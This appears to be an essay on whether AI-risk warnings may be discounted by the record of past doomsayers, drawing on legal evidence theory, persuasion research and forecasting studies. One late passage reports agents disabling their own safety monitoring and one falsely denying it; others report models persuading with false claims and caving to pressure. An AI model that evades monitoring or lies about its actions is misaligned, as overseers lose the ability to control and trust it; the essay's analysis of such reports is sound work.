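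Enoch and his co-authors do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other is less respectable epistemically but convicts fewer innocent people. They consider choosing the first a kind of fetishism. They distrust statistics in court because of how convicting on them affects incentives. If 98% of a crowd has gatecrashed and a court will convict anyone present on that basis, a person deciding whether to buy a ticket gains no legal protection by buying one.

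Similarly, people who expect their warnings to be dismissed however carefully they argue have less reason to be careful. But Gardiner replies to the legal version of this argument that people usually have other incentives to behave well. People who give warnings do too, since they may want to convince experts or avoid embarrassment. The incentive argument also applies mainly to readers who dismiss warnings unread, because those who read an argument and then discount it somewhat still reward careful arguments more than careless ones.

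### Normic support

According to Smith, evidence normically supports a claim if the evidence being true and the claim false would require more explanation than both being true. If a sofa looks red but isn't, there must be some explanation, such as a red lamp. If a witness says the bus was a Blue Bus and it wasn't, perhaps she lied, or another company had copied the logo. But if the evidence is that the Blue Bus company owns 70% of the buses, and the bus belonged to someone else, no explanation is needed, because 30% of the buses do.

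High probabilities do not change this. Smith uses an example by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and a court tries one of the 100, chosen at random. The prisoner on trial could be the one who took no part. In *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith calls such a doubt passive, because it makes sense without a story to explain it. By contrast, if the police find unpaid goods in a shopper's bag, anyone who doubts the shopper's guilt has to suggest how the goods got there.

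Suppose 98% of the warnings from some class have been false and a new one comes true. It could just be one of the 2%, so the track record leaves room for doubt about whether this warning is false. By contrast, if engineers had inspected a levee and declared it sound, and it then collapsed, everyone would want to know what went wrong.

Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, gives a reason to doubt that a successful warning from a bad class would need no explanation. In his example, climate change threatens 98% of insect species but not the bark beetle. If someone picked an insect species at random and it happened to be one of the safe 2%, that would need no explanation. The bark beetle's safety does need one, because it is a particular species and biologists can reasonably ask what makes it different.

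He builds a legal case on the same pattern. Of 1,000 people at a bullfight, only 300 have paid, and leaflets in the arena say that opponents of bullfighting organized the gatecrashing. Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, is in the audience. Surveys show that 86% of people in their early twenties disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis bought a ticket, his attendance would need explaining, so the statistics normically support the claim that he gatecrashed. Holding him liable on the basis of those statistics would still be wrong.

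AI warnings are not picked at random. If one came true after a long series of failed warnings by similar people, many would ask what made it different, just as they would about the bark beetle. On that view, the class record normically supports dismissing the warning. Smith's test therefore does not settle the question of class-based discounting, because the answer depends on whether the hearer regards the warning as a random draw from its class or as a case with its own features.

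The test may also exclude too much. Smith says a DNA match from a database search cannot prove guilt by itself, because an innocent person might match by chance. Marcello Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that, if so, virtually no other trial evidence would pass the test either. Smith stands by his view but thinks a match can still contribute to a conviction. If the suspect also lies about where he was, his innocence would require an explanation, and the match can make the innocent explanations very improbable.

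A reader of a warning could combine evidence in the same way. Suppose the reader notices that the author omits a well-known study that points the other way. The author may have had a good reason, but that is less likely if people in the author's class regularly leave out inconvenient studies. The track record makes this particular suspicion about the text more serious, though it would not have justified calling the argument defective on its own.

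### What these accounts leave untouched

None of these three accounts implies that a group statistic leaves the probability unchanged. Thomson says that rationality requires 60% confidence that the taxi belonged to Red Cab. Enoch and his co-authors say that statistical evidence is often good and genuinely probative. Smith thinks that merely believing Joe is a thief does him an injustice, but that one could perhaps justifiably believe he is very likely to be one. These accounts concern when a court may reach a verdict or a person may believe something outright. The strong claim is that two probabilities are equal, so even if one of these accounts is completely right, it gives no reason to set the last factor in the odds equation to 1.

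A hearer who knows only the track record can say that warnings like this are usually wrong, but isn't entitled to say that this one is wrong. Thomson uses a lottery to explain why the difference matters. Bert holds five of the 100 tickets, and Alfred, who has no inside information, tells him, "I know you are going to lose", and advises him to throw them away. Alfred's statement is 95% likely to be true, but Bert could lose money by relying on it, and he would be right to complain when he learned that Alfred had only the odds to go on. A speaker should be surer of having a guarantee the more the listener would lose by relying on a mistaken assurance, compared with what he would lose by ignoring a correct one.

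Someone who argues from the fact that prophets of doom are usually wrong to assure the public that AI will not cause a catastrophe is in Alfred's position, but with much higher stakes. Thomson also weighs what people lose by not relying on a true assurance. If AI is safe, people who refuse to believe it may give up medicines and other benefits, so the speaker's burden depends on that loss as well as the loss from relying on a false assurance.

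### The generic crime and the specific crime

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, take a bolder position that would help defenders of the strong claim. They accept that evidence is a matter of probability, but argue that profiling evidence raises the probability that a defendant committed the crime in question only minimally, if at all. By profiling evidence they mean evidence that the defendant has a stable characteristic, such as a criminal record, and that people with it commit crimes of the relevant type more often than others do.

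They first set out the case against their own view. Suppose prior offenders commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1% of its population. The likelihood ratio for a suspect's criminal record then seems to be

P(prior offender | burglar) / P(prior offender | not the burglar) ≈ 0.80 / 0.01 = 80

If a matching shoe size had made the suspect's guilt 50% likely, the criminal record would raise this to about 99%. They apply the same reasoning to a real American case from 1994, in which police suspected two Hmong brothers of drug trafficking. People of Hmong ancestry made up 6% of the population of Minneapolis but were involved in 95% of its smuggling cases, a ratio of roughly 15. If a drug parcel sent to the brothers' address made their guilt 50% likely, their ancestry would raise this to more than 90%.

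Di Bello and his co-authors think this reasoning confuses two hypotheses. The generic hypothesis is that the suspect has committed, or will commit, some burglary. The specific hypothesis is that the suspect committed the burglary at this address on this night. The ratio of 80 applies to the generic hypothesis, but a court has to decide the specific one.

They then try to calculate the specific ratio. The denominator is about 1%, because burglars are so rare that the share of prior offenders among people who did not commit this burglary is about the same as in the whole population. The numerator is the probability that the person who did commit it has a record. They say that this probability, and therefore the ratio, is unknown unless the court has grounds for thinking that this burglary was typical in the relevant way. Burglaries differ in place, time and method, and the people who commit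 them differ too. A skilled lock-picker who enters a house in a rich neighbourhood by day may be much less likely to have a record than the average burglar. The authors reject using the figure for burglars in general, which would make the numerator 80% and the ratio 80. They also reject the argument that a single event has no bearing on someone's long-standing characteristics, which would make the numerator 1% and the ratio 1.

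An appendix gives an example with four equally common kinds of burglary:

| Kind of burglary | Burglars with a record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 |
| All burglaries | about 74% | 74 |

If the crime took place in a wealthy area by day, the right ratio is 40, little more than half the overall figure. If the court doesn't know which kind of crime it was, the authors consider the ratio effectively undefined. They compare this situation to hearing a witness when nobody knows how far away she stood or how good the light was. They say we should admit that we can't tell whether the testimony is evidence at all, rather than average over the possibilities.

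Their example is better evidence against their view than for it. Every ratio in the table is far above 1, so a criminal record is strong evidence of specific guilt whichever kind of burglary it was. The ratio would be 1 only if prior offenders were as rare among burglars of that kind as among the general public. Someone who doesn't know the kind of burglary and has to state a probability can average the four ratios, which gives 74. Someone who refuses to average and leaves the odds unchanged is in effect assuming a ratio of 1. Later in the paper, the authors say that the specific ratio is close to 1, but this doesn't follow from its being unknown.

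Part of the unease about profiling has a simpler explanation. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, 100 of them have a criminal record, and one of the 10,000 committed a burglary. If the burglar has an 80% chance of being among the 100, each of them has a 0.8% chance of being guilty, and each of the other 9,900 has a chance of about 0.002%. A record makes someone about 400 times as likely to be the burglar, yet at least 99 of the 100 people with one are innocent of this burglary. In the shoe-size example, the probability of guilt reaches 99% only because the shoe size had already raised it to 50%.

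### From burglars to warnings

In the case of doomsayers, the generic hypothesis is that warnings of this type tend to fail, and the specific hypothesis is that this warning will fail. A failure rate directly supports the generic hypothesis. To apply that rate to a particular argument, readers have to assume that its author produced it in the way typical of the class.

Suppose a class contains 100 past warnings, two of which came true. Seventy were religious prophecies, and none of them came true. Twenty-five extended a single trend into the future, and one came true. The other five analysed how a particular machine or structure could fail, and one came true.

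Someone who knows only that a new warning belongs to this class should give it a 2% chance. A reader who finds that it analyses a mechanism has reason to use that group's figure of 20% instead, though five cases are too few to trust it much. If the warning turns out to be a simple extension of one trend presented in technical vocabulary, the figure is 4%. If it turns out to be a prophecy in disguise, the relevant record is worse than that of the whole class. Choosing among the many possible groupings is a separate problem.

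One difference between the two cases favours class statistics. To get from a suspect's criminal record to this burglary, one has to infer a particular event from a general tendency. The record of a class of warnings is already a count of particular warnings, so a hearer who knows only that a new warning belongs to the class can apply the 2% directly. The mistake that Di Bello and his co-authors describe becomes possible once the hearer knows more but keeps using the figure for the whole class. Their argument is therefore more useful to someone who has read the warning than to someone who hasn't.

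Reading the argument still doesn't make the record irrelevant. The text may show that its author analysed a mechanism but not what the author left out, so readers have to judge the omissions partly by what similar authors have done. If they have no idea how typical this author is, they should be less sure how much to discount the argument, but that doesn't justify assuming it needs no discount.

### Forecasting is not punishment

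The legal debate assumes that one side must prove its case and that the court lets the defendant go if that side fails. A person wondering about AI has no such default, because even someone who refuses to form an opinion about the danger still has to act in some way, for example by supporting or opposing limits on the technology. Enoch and his co-authors accept that statistics can make actions rational outside court. Their example is avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a questionable track record, which requires no individualized evidence about today's sandwich.

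Di Bello and his co-authors also limit their conclusion. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may consider the defendant's earlier crimes, age, employment and drug use, and this is less controversial than using such facts to convict. The authors conjecture that this is partly because the judge is estimating the risk of any future offence, not assigning responsibility for a particular one. They similarly distinguish taking a precaution, as when someone becomes more alert on walking into a high-crime area, from accusing someone without evidence, as when a person who has just been robbed sees two strangers and seizes the one whose ethnicity is common in such areas.

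Deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is seems closer to being alert than to accusing a stranger. But the walker and the deli customer both use statistics as a reason to take a precaution, and they lose very little if they are wrong, whereas someone who cites the record of failed prophets uses statistics as a reason not to take one. The pretrial comparison is also imperfect, because a judge asks whether the defendant will commit any offence, while a warning about AI concerns one kind of catastrophe with one proposed cause. Class statistics are best suited to helping an office that receives hundreds of warnings a year decide how many to investigate, and are less suited to judging a warning that an official has already investigated.

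Critics of individualized evidence also point out that all evidence relies on generalizations. Calling the witness to the bus accident 70% reliable just means that she, or people like her, have been right in about 70% of similar cases. Thomson is not sure that all evidence is ultimately statistical, but argues that someone could accept this and still consistently defend individualized evidence. Di Bello and his co-authors accept that all evidence relies on generalizations, but say that case-specific evidence is tied to a time and place and to a causal story about the crime. In their view, a witness's report of seeing a young man at the scene counts against a defendant who is a young man, but the fact that young men commit more crimes of this type does not, even though "young man" is equally broad in both cases.

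Defenders of the case for AI risk also generalize. Nobody has observed the machines they worry about, so they infer how more powerful AI systems will behave from how existing ones do. They can fairly ask whether a failed prediction about population growth has much to do with AI, but they can't reject every inference from a class to a new member of it without losing part of their own argument.

Even courts do not consistently reject statistics. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* discusses lawsuits over harm from toxic substances, where courts treat statistical evidence as sufficient for liability. Mortini mentions the doctrine of market share liability, under which manufacturers may each have to pay according to their share of sales when nobody can establish whose defective product did the harm. This is quite close to making the Blue Bus Company pay 70% of the damages.

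A moral argument against class-based discounting remains. According to the thesis of moral encroachment, a belief that could wrong someone can require more evidence than an equally probable belief about the weather. The thesis may therefore count against believing that a warner is a crank or a fraud only because others in her class were. It counts less against believing that no catastrophe is coming, since that belief is not about her, although the people who would die if the warning were true are another moral reason to demand good evidence before dismissing it. Once a hearer has considered her argument fairly, she can no longer complain that nobody listened, but she could still complain if the hearer assumed she was dishonest because others were. In this form, the thesis raises the standard for flatly believing that she is wrong, but the hearer may still give her warning a lower probability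 because of the class's record.

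## Can hearers tell a sound argument from a persuasive one?

How much weight a reader should give past doomsayers' track record after reading an argument depends on how often unsound arguments convince that reader. In the soundness model, the expert accepted 1% of unsound arguments and the ordinary reader accepted 30%, but both figures were invented. Nobody has measured the rate for arguments about AI catastrophe, because nobody can yet say for certain which of them are sound. But psychologists have studied how people respond to good and bad arguments on other subjects, and several groups of researchers have recorded how much arguments about AI risk change people's estimates of that risk.

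### The argument or the expert

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded report urging the university to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half the students heard eight strong arguments, which relied on statistics and other data. The rest heard eight weak ones, which relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the report's author who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The experimenters attributed the report either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. They also told half the students that the change might come the next year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might come in ten years.

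The table shows the average attitude to the exam in each group, in standardized units. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

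Students who might have to sit the exam responded strongly to the arguments and hardly at all to the source. Among students with nothing at stake, the source had about twice as much effect as the arguments.

The experiment seems to predict that readers who fear AI could kill them within ten years will attend to the argument and ignore the record of past doomsayers, because they have more at stake than a student facing an exam. But the source labels only modestly changed how students saw the speaker. On an 11-point scale, they rated the speaker's qualifications 1.1 points higher when the report came from the commission, and 2.7 points higher when the arguments were strong. A source with a very bad reputation might have mattered more, even to students who expected to take the exam.

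The students also may not have been responding to soundness. Petty and colleagues had pretested the arguments on other students and chosen as strong the ones that drew mostly favourable thoughts. Their result therefore shows that arguments people like will persuade people who are paying attention, which the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe considered true by definition.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) took up O'Keefe's complaint. Two judges went through the materials that Petty and Cacioppo used, with a standard list of questions for evaluating arguments, and found that the strong arguments really were better. They were better in two ways, however. Their evidence made it more probable that the exam would have the promised effects, and the effects themselves were more attractive. (One of the weak arguments promised that students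 would become more anxious.)

The researchers then separated these qualities in an experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. Every student read that an oral final exam would bring higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries, but half read versions with flaws in the evidence. For example, all versions reported that grades had risen by 34% at a university with such an exam, and the flawed versions added that this university had replaced all lectures with tutorials in the same period. The flaws made no measurable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who might have to take the exam. The students also wrote down what they thought while reading, and two of the 302 thoughts that the researchers analysed mentioned the flaws.

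With 15 students for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in attitudes. The list of thoughts is harder to dismiss, because the researchers had tested beforehand whether readers saw the flaws and had adjusted the text where necessary. The result is discouraging for readers of warnings about AI, since all arguments for AI catastrophe, sound or unsound, predict something terrible, and the Nijmegen students overlooked the kind of difference that separates them, which is how probable their premises are.

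### Forecasters who exchanged arguments for months

The Nijmegen students read a short text once. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had far more time. The tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) to estimate the chances of various global disasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had four stages and offered incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

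Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a second project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project had only 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were AI safety researchers and other knowledgeable people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated on an online forum and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarize the other's view.

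The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned group's median went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. The arguments may not have caused even this much convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI risk.

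Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments closely resembled the concerned group's own list, and vice versa.

One explanation is obstinacy. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and refuses to learn from a good argument will stay at 0.1%. But so will a sceptic who responds reasonably to an argument that would sound equally good if it were false, because its likelihood ratio is 1. A third sceptic may have already taken the argument into account during the first tournament, and should not count it again. All three end with the same forecast, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which kind of sceptic took part.

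Karger and colleagues lean towards something like obstinacy as the explanation for why participants' views didn't move. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. These findings are about the worried participants and tell us much less about why the superforecasters didn't change their views.

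The second project gives some reason to think the sceptics were not simply refusing to listen. They expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. They put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. They typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real AI systems would change their minds. One concerned participant, asked for the sceptics' best arguments, wrote that long chains of reasoning about vague concepts such as intelligence are a type of argument that is often wrong.

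After dozens of hours with the arguments, the sceptics were thus still using class-based discounting, but by kind of argument rather than kind of person. Whether they were right depends on how often arguments of that kind fail, and they had no count of those failures. But someone who gives every long theoretical argument a ratio near 1 will look exactly like an obstinate person until there is a demonstration.

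An experimenter could tell obstinate readers from easily impressed ones by giving every reader both sound and unsound arguments about questions with known answers. Obstinate readers would ignore both kinds, while easily impressed readers would accept both. Neither project did this. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found no link between views about long-term risk and accuracy on the questions that have since been settled, so it does not show who judged the arguments better either.

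Other disputes do not always end in such a stalemate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with an opponent to resolve a disagreement. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. However, these scholars had usually collected new data together, while the forecasters relied mostly on arguments.

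### A single evening at Harvard

Newcomers respond more visibly to the argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for AI catastrophe, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI development goes largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

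People who had already heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4 points, though only two of them changed their answers. The least informed also gained the most confidence.

This pattern is ambiguous in the same way as the forecasters' lack of movement. Experts may not have changed their views because they saw weaknesses that newcomers missed, or because they already knew the arguments. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on this subject, one of the researchers gave it, and no comparison group heard an equally polished talk for a false conclusion. Without such a group, we can't tell from the size of the shift whether the listeners were discerning or impressionable.

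The shift was also not much larger than the sceptical forecasters' when both are measured as changes in odds. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and going from 0.10% to 0.12% multiplies them by 1.2. By Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio this small moves an undecided person's probability by several percentage points but barely moves that of someone who is nearly certain.

The material shown with an argument may matter as much as the argument itself. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, reports that in a survey of about 570 people, arguments for AI risk raised estimates by an average of 1.3% when they appeared alone. When counterarguments appeared beside them, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. If that is right, an author can influence whether estimates rise or fall by including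 or omitting counterarguments.

### Persuasion by language models

Language models let researchers test the same persuader on many claims, true and false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, then checked the models' factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

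In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues had participants talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers removed the model's safeguards and told it to argue for the theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Being persuaded by such a conversation is therefore almost no evidence about whether the theory is true (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). However, the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. It apparently needed false factual claims to persuade people of falsehoods, and readers can check such claims.

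People do not seem to discount what a machine tells them. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who believed it was human. This is only a correlation, and some participants may have decided their opponent was an AI because it argued so well. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that AI dialogues weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought the AI was human. The content of the dialogues seems to explain most of that effect, which is encouraging only if the content is true.

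In the river town, hiring someone to argue cleverly used to cost money. Now any resident with an opinion about the levee can produce an expert-sounding memo in a minute, so fluency and technical detail are weaker evidence that somebody has studied the levee. A reader who cannot check such a memo has more reason than before to ask where it came from.

### Critics as a second contestant

Published criticism can help readers judge a text, because critics have a motive to present the strongest objection they can find. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied how people reason about speakers with such motives. They used a game in which a player judges whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is more than five inches. A contestant who can see all the sticks reveals one of them, and earns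 a reward if the player answers "longer".

Suppose the contestant reveals a six-inch stick, which taken at face value is slight evidence for "longer". But a contestant who had a nine-inch stick would have shown it, so the six-inch stick suggests that the others are short. Of 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their best evidence. When these participants saw such weak evidence, they moved against the contestant, to an average of about 35 on a scale where 50 is undecided. The rest stayed at 50.

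A reader of the case for AI catastrophe can reason in this way about both sides. If the ablest critics offer only weak objections after twenty years, that is some evidence that no strong ones exist. If the defenders' best example of dangerous behaviour is unimpressive, that counts against them. The only technical skill this inference requires is recognizing a weak point, but that can be difficult. Although everyone can see that six inches is less than nine, the Nijmegen students could not see that a switch to tutorials spoiled the evidence about an exam.

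### AI models as assessors

A reader might ask an AI model to find the weak points instead. Models are trained on more text about machine learning than almost any person has read, but the name on a text can change how they rate it. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered test in which five chat systems and one specialized evaluator gave 2,976 ratings to six short policy arguments under various names. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to the peace group CODEPINK, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the two names made almost no difference (0.742 and 0.721).

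The model was therefore not just marking CODEPINK down. Loi thinks a likely explanation is that the security argument did not fit the position one would expect from CODEPINK, and that this mismatch affected the argument's score. The effect varied across the six systems, two of which showed only small differences on every pair of names tested.

Models can also give up correct answers under pressure. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested one model on questions it normally got wrong only 0.9% of the time, adding notes that favoured a wrong answer. A hesitant note from another participant, placed after the answer options, raised the error rate to 6.6%. An assertive note in the same place from the session's organizer raised it to 49.9%. When the organizer's note came before the question and included a false rationale, the model got 90% of the questions wrong. In a study of moral dilemmas,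 however, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that five newer models were much less influenced by who had supposedly made an earlier judgement.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models the same piece of information either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models' probability estimates changed 2 to 9 points less with the second wording. People discount hearsay too, and often should. But in several set-ups the models also moved in the wrong direction more often with the second wording, and a discount for hearsay should only make a change smaller.

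Loi thinks models should ignore the source of a claim that can be checked directly, but should consider who is speaking and what they stand to lose when a reader has to take someone's word. The mistake is to mix judgments of the claim and its source into a single score. This leads readers of warnings to penalize an argument twice for the same fact. For example, a model may mark an argument down because its author is a known doomer, and the reader may then lower the score again because doomers have a poor record.

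Readers can reduce this problem by removing the author's name before asking a model to assess the text, or by submitting the text under several names and comparing the answers. Neither precaution is reliable for a famous argument, because a model trained on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may recognize the reasoning. The companies that sell the leading models also have a stake in their models' answers about AI risk.

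### Checking one premise at a time

A long argument is easier to check in pieces. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A reader can then test the factual premises against observations and ask a specialist about the causal ones, but neither will settle the moral ones.

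The forecasters' discussions similarly narrowed down what they disagreed about. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so that premise doesn't explain their disagreement. They differed on when AI would be far ahead of people at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

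They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, a change both sides agreed on in advance.

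A more modest premise in the same part of the argument is that AI agents will sometimes weaken human oversight without being asked. OpenAI's disclosures of October 2026 bear directly on this premise. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported 19 published cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of that month. A few days later, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

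These cases establish the modest premise, since "sometimes" requires only a few examples. A reader can accept it without trusting Yudkowsky, Coxon or anyone else who has predicted disaster, so their record no longer matters to this step. The reader does have to trust OpenAI, but a company seems to have little reason to invent failures of its own safety systems. Loi warns, however, that admitting a weakness can also win an audience over, and Serazio would add that dangerous products sound powerful.

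The disclosures give less support to the stronger premise in the case for catastrophe, that machines with aims of their own will work against human control. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence at a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The 19 cases also don't show how often agents behave like this, because there is no count of how many times they ran. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this sort of difficulty, suggesting that when asked about an AI resisting shutdown, people who think AI is dangerous would picture an alarming event, while sceptics would picture something that only technically met the definition.

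Suppose a reader gives each of the four premises in the case for AI catastrophe a 60% probability, for a combined probability of about 13%. If the reader then raises the premise about human control to 80%, the combined probability rises to about 17%. This is a real change, and the reader can say exactly what caused it, but the other three premises are still at 60%.

How someone divides an argument into steps also affects how probable its conclusion seems. Several sceptics said that extinction was improbable because many separate things would have to go wrong. One concerned participant answered that survival also requires many things to go right. Both descriptions can be accurate, and someone who multiplies the probabilities on only one list will tend to find that list's conclusion improbable. A reader can guard against this by estimating each step assuming the earlier ones have happened,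 and by trying the other side's list.

Some premises also remain hard to check even when the argument is broken into smaller parts. No incident in 2026 can settle whether governments and companies will fail to stop a dangerous system that does not exist yet. To judge that premise, a reader has to rely partly on other people's forecasts, so such forecasters' track record is still relevant.

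## What the record of past warnings shows, and whose record applies

Anyone who discounts a warning because of the kind of warning it is needs to know how often warnings of that kind have been right. People who cite the record of past doomsayers usually give examples rather than a count. The political scientist John Mueller gives some of the best examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026).

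### A century of predicted catastrophes

After the First World War, with its heavy use of chemical weapons, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization, but armies hardly used chemical weapons in the Second World War. Soon after that war, H. G. Wells announced that the end of all life was near and unavoidable. The American diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee warned that the Second World War had not been the climax of a series of increasingly intense wars. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. According to *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller, humanity would soon have to choose between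 destroying itself and getting rid of nuclear weapons, but it has done neither. The Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired, and people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and later about AI.

Mueller's examples are much better than a list of street preachers would be. Morgenthau was eminent and well informed, and thousands of the weapons he feared existed. An intelligent reader in 1979 could have checked his reasoning and found little wrong with it. Alarm has also continued after each particular fear passed, which suggests that it comes partly from the people who raise it.

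Other writers tell the same story with different examples. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation and global warming. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One of its examples is the *New Republic*'s 1964 announcement of an age of famine.

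Mueller does not explain how he chose his cases, and they are less independent than they look. Grew, Toynbee, Morgenthau and *The Fate of the Earth* were all wrong for the same reason, that no third world war has happened, so these four cases count as only one failure. Few of the predictions were about extinction. The prime minister was wrong about the end of European civilization, but the war he expected came and killed tens of millions of people, so it seems harsh to score him the same as someone who predicted a disaster that never arrived.

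Mueller complains that today's alarmists are cagier than Morgenthau. If people who put the risk from AI at 10% are still here in a decade, he writes, they can claim to have been 90% right. His complaint is fair for a single forecast, since no one outcome can refute a forecast of 10%, but a large set of such forecasts can be tested. Suppose thirty people each give a 10% chance to a different, unrelated catastrophe, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of this would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the true risk was 1% each time, it would be about 74%. This record would therefore favour a risk of 1% over 10% by about 17 to 1.

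Nobody seems to have assembled thirty such forecasts. Until someone does, it matters what each warner claimed. If 5% of a class of warnings came true, that would show that people who had spoken with Morgenthau's certainty were far too confident, but it is what we should expect from people who had put the chance at 5%.

### Trains, colliders and computers

Historical fears about new technologies were mostly of harms smaller than the end of the world. People who dismiss AI risk sometimes say the opposite, that every new technology, including trains and electricity, was once expected to end the world.

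| Alarm | What people feared | Where specialists stood |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 19th century | Speed and jolting would injure the brain and drive passengers mad | Some doctors shared the fear |
| Electricity, 1880s and 1890s | Overhead wires and alternating current would electrocute people | Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current, which his rival sold |
| The millennium bug, 2000 | Banks, power grids and aircraft would fail | Programmers thought the fault was real and spent years fixing it |
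| The Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | A black hole would swallow the Earth | Physicists rejected the fear |
| Civilian nuclear power | Accidents and radiation | Specialists mostly thought the public overestimated the danger |

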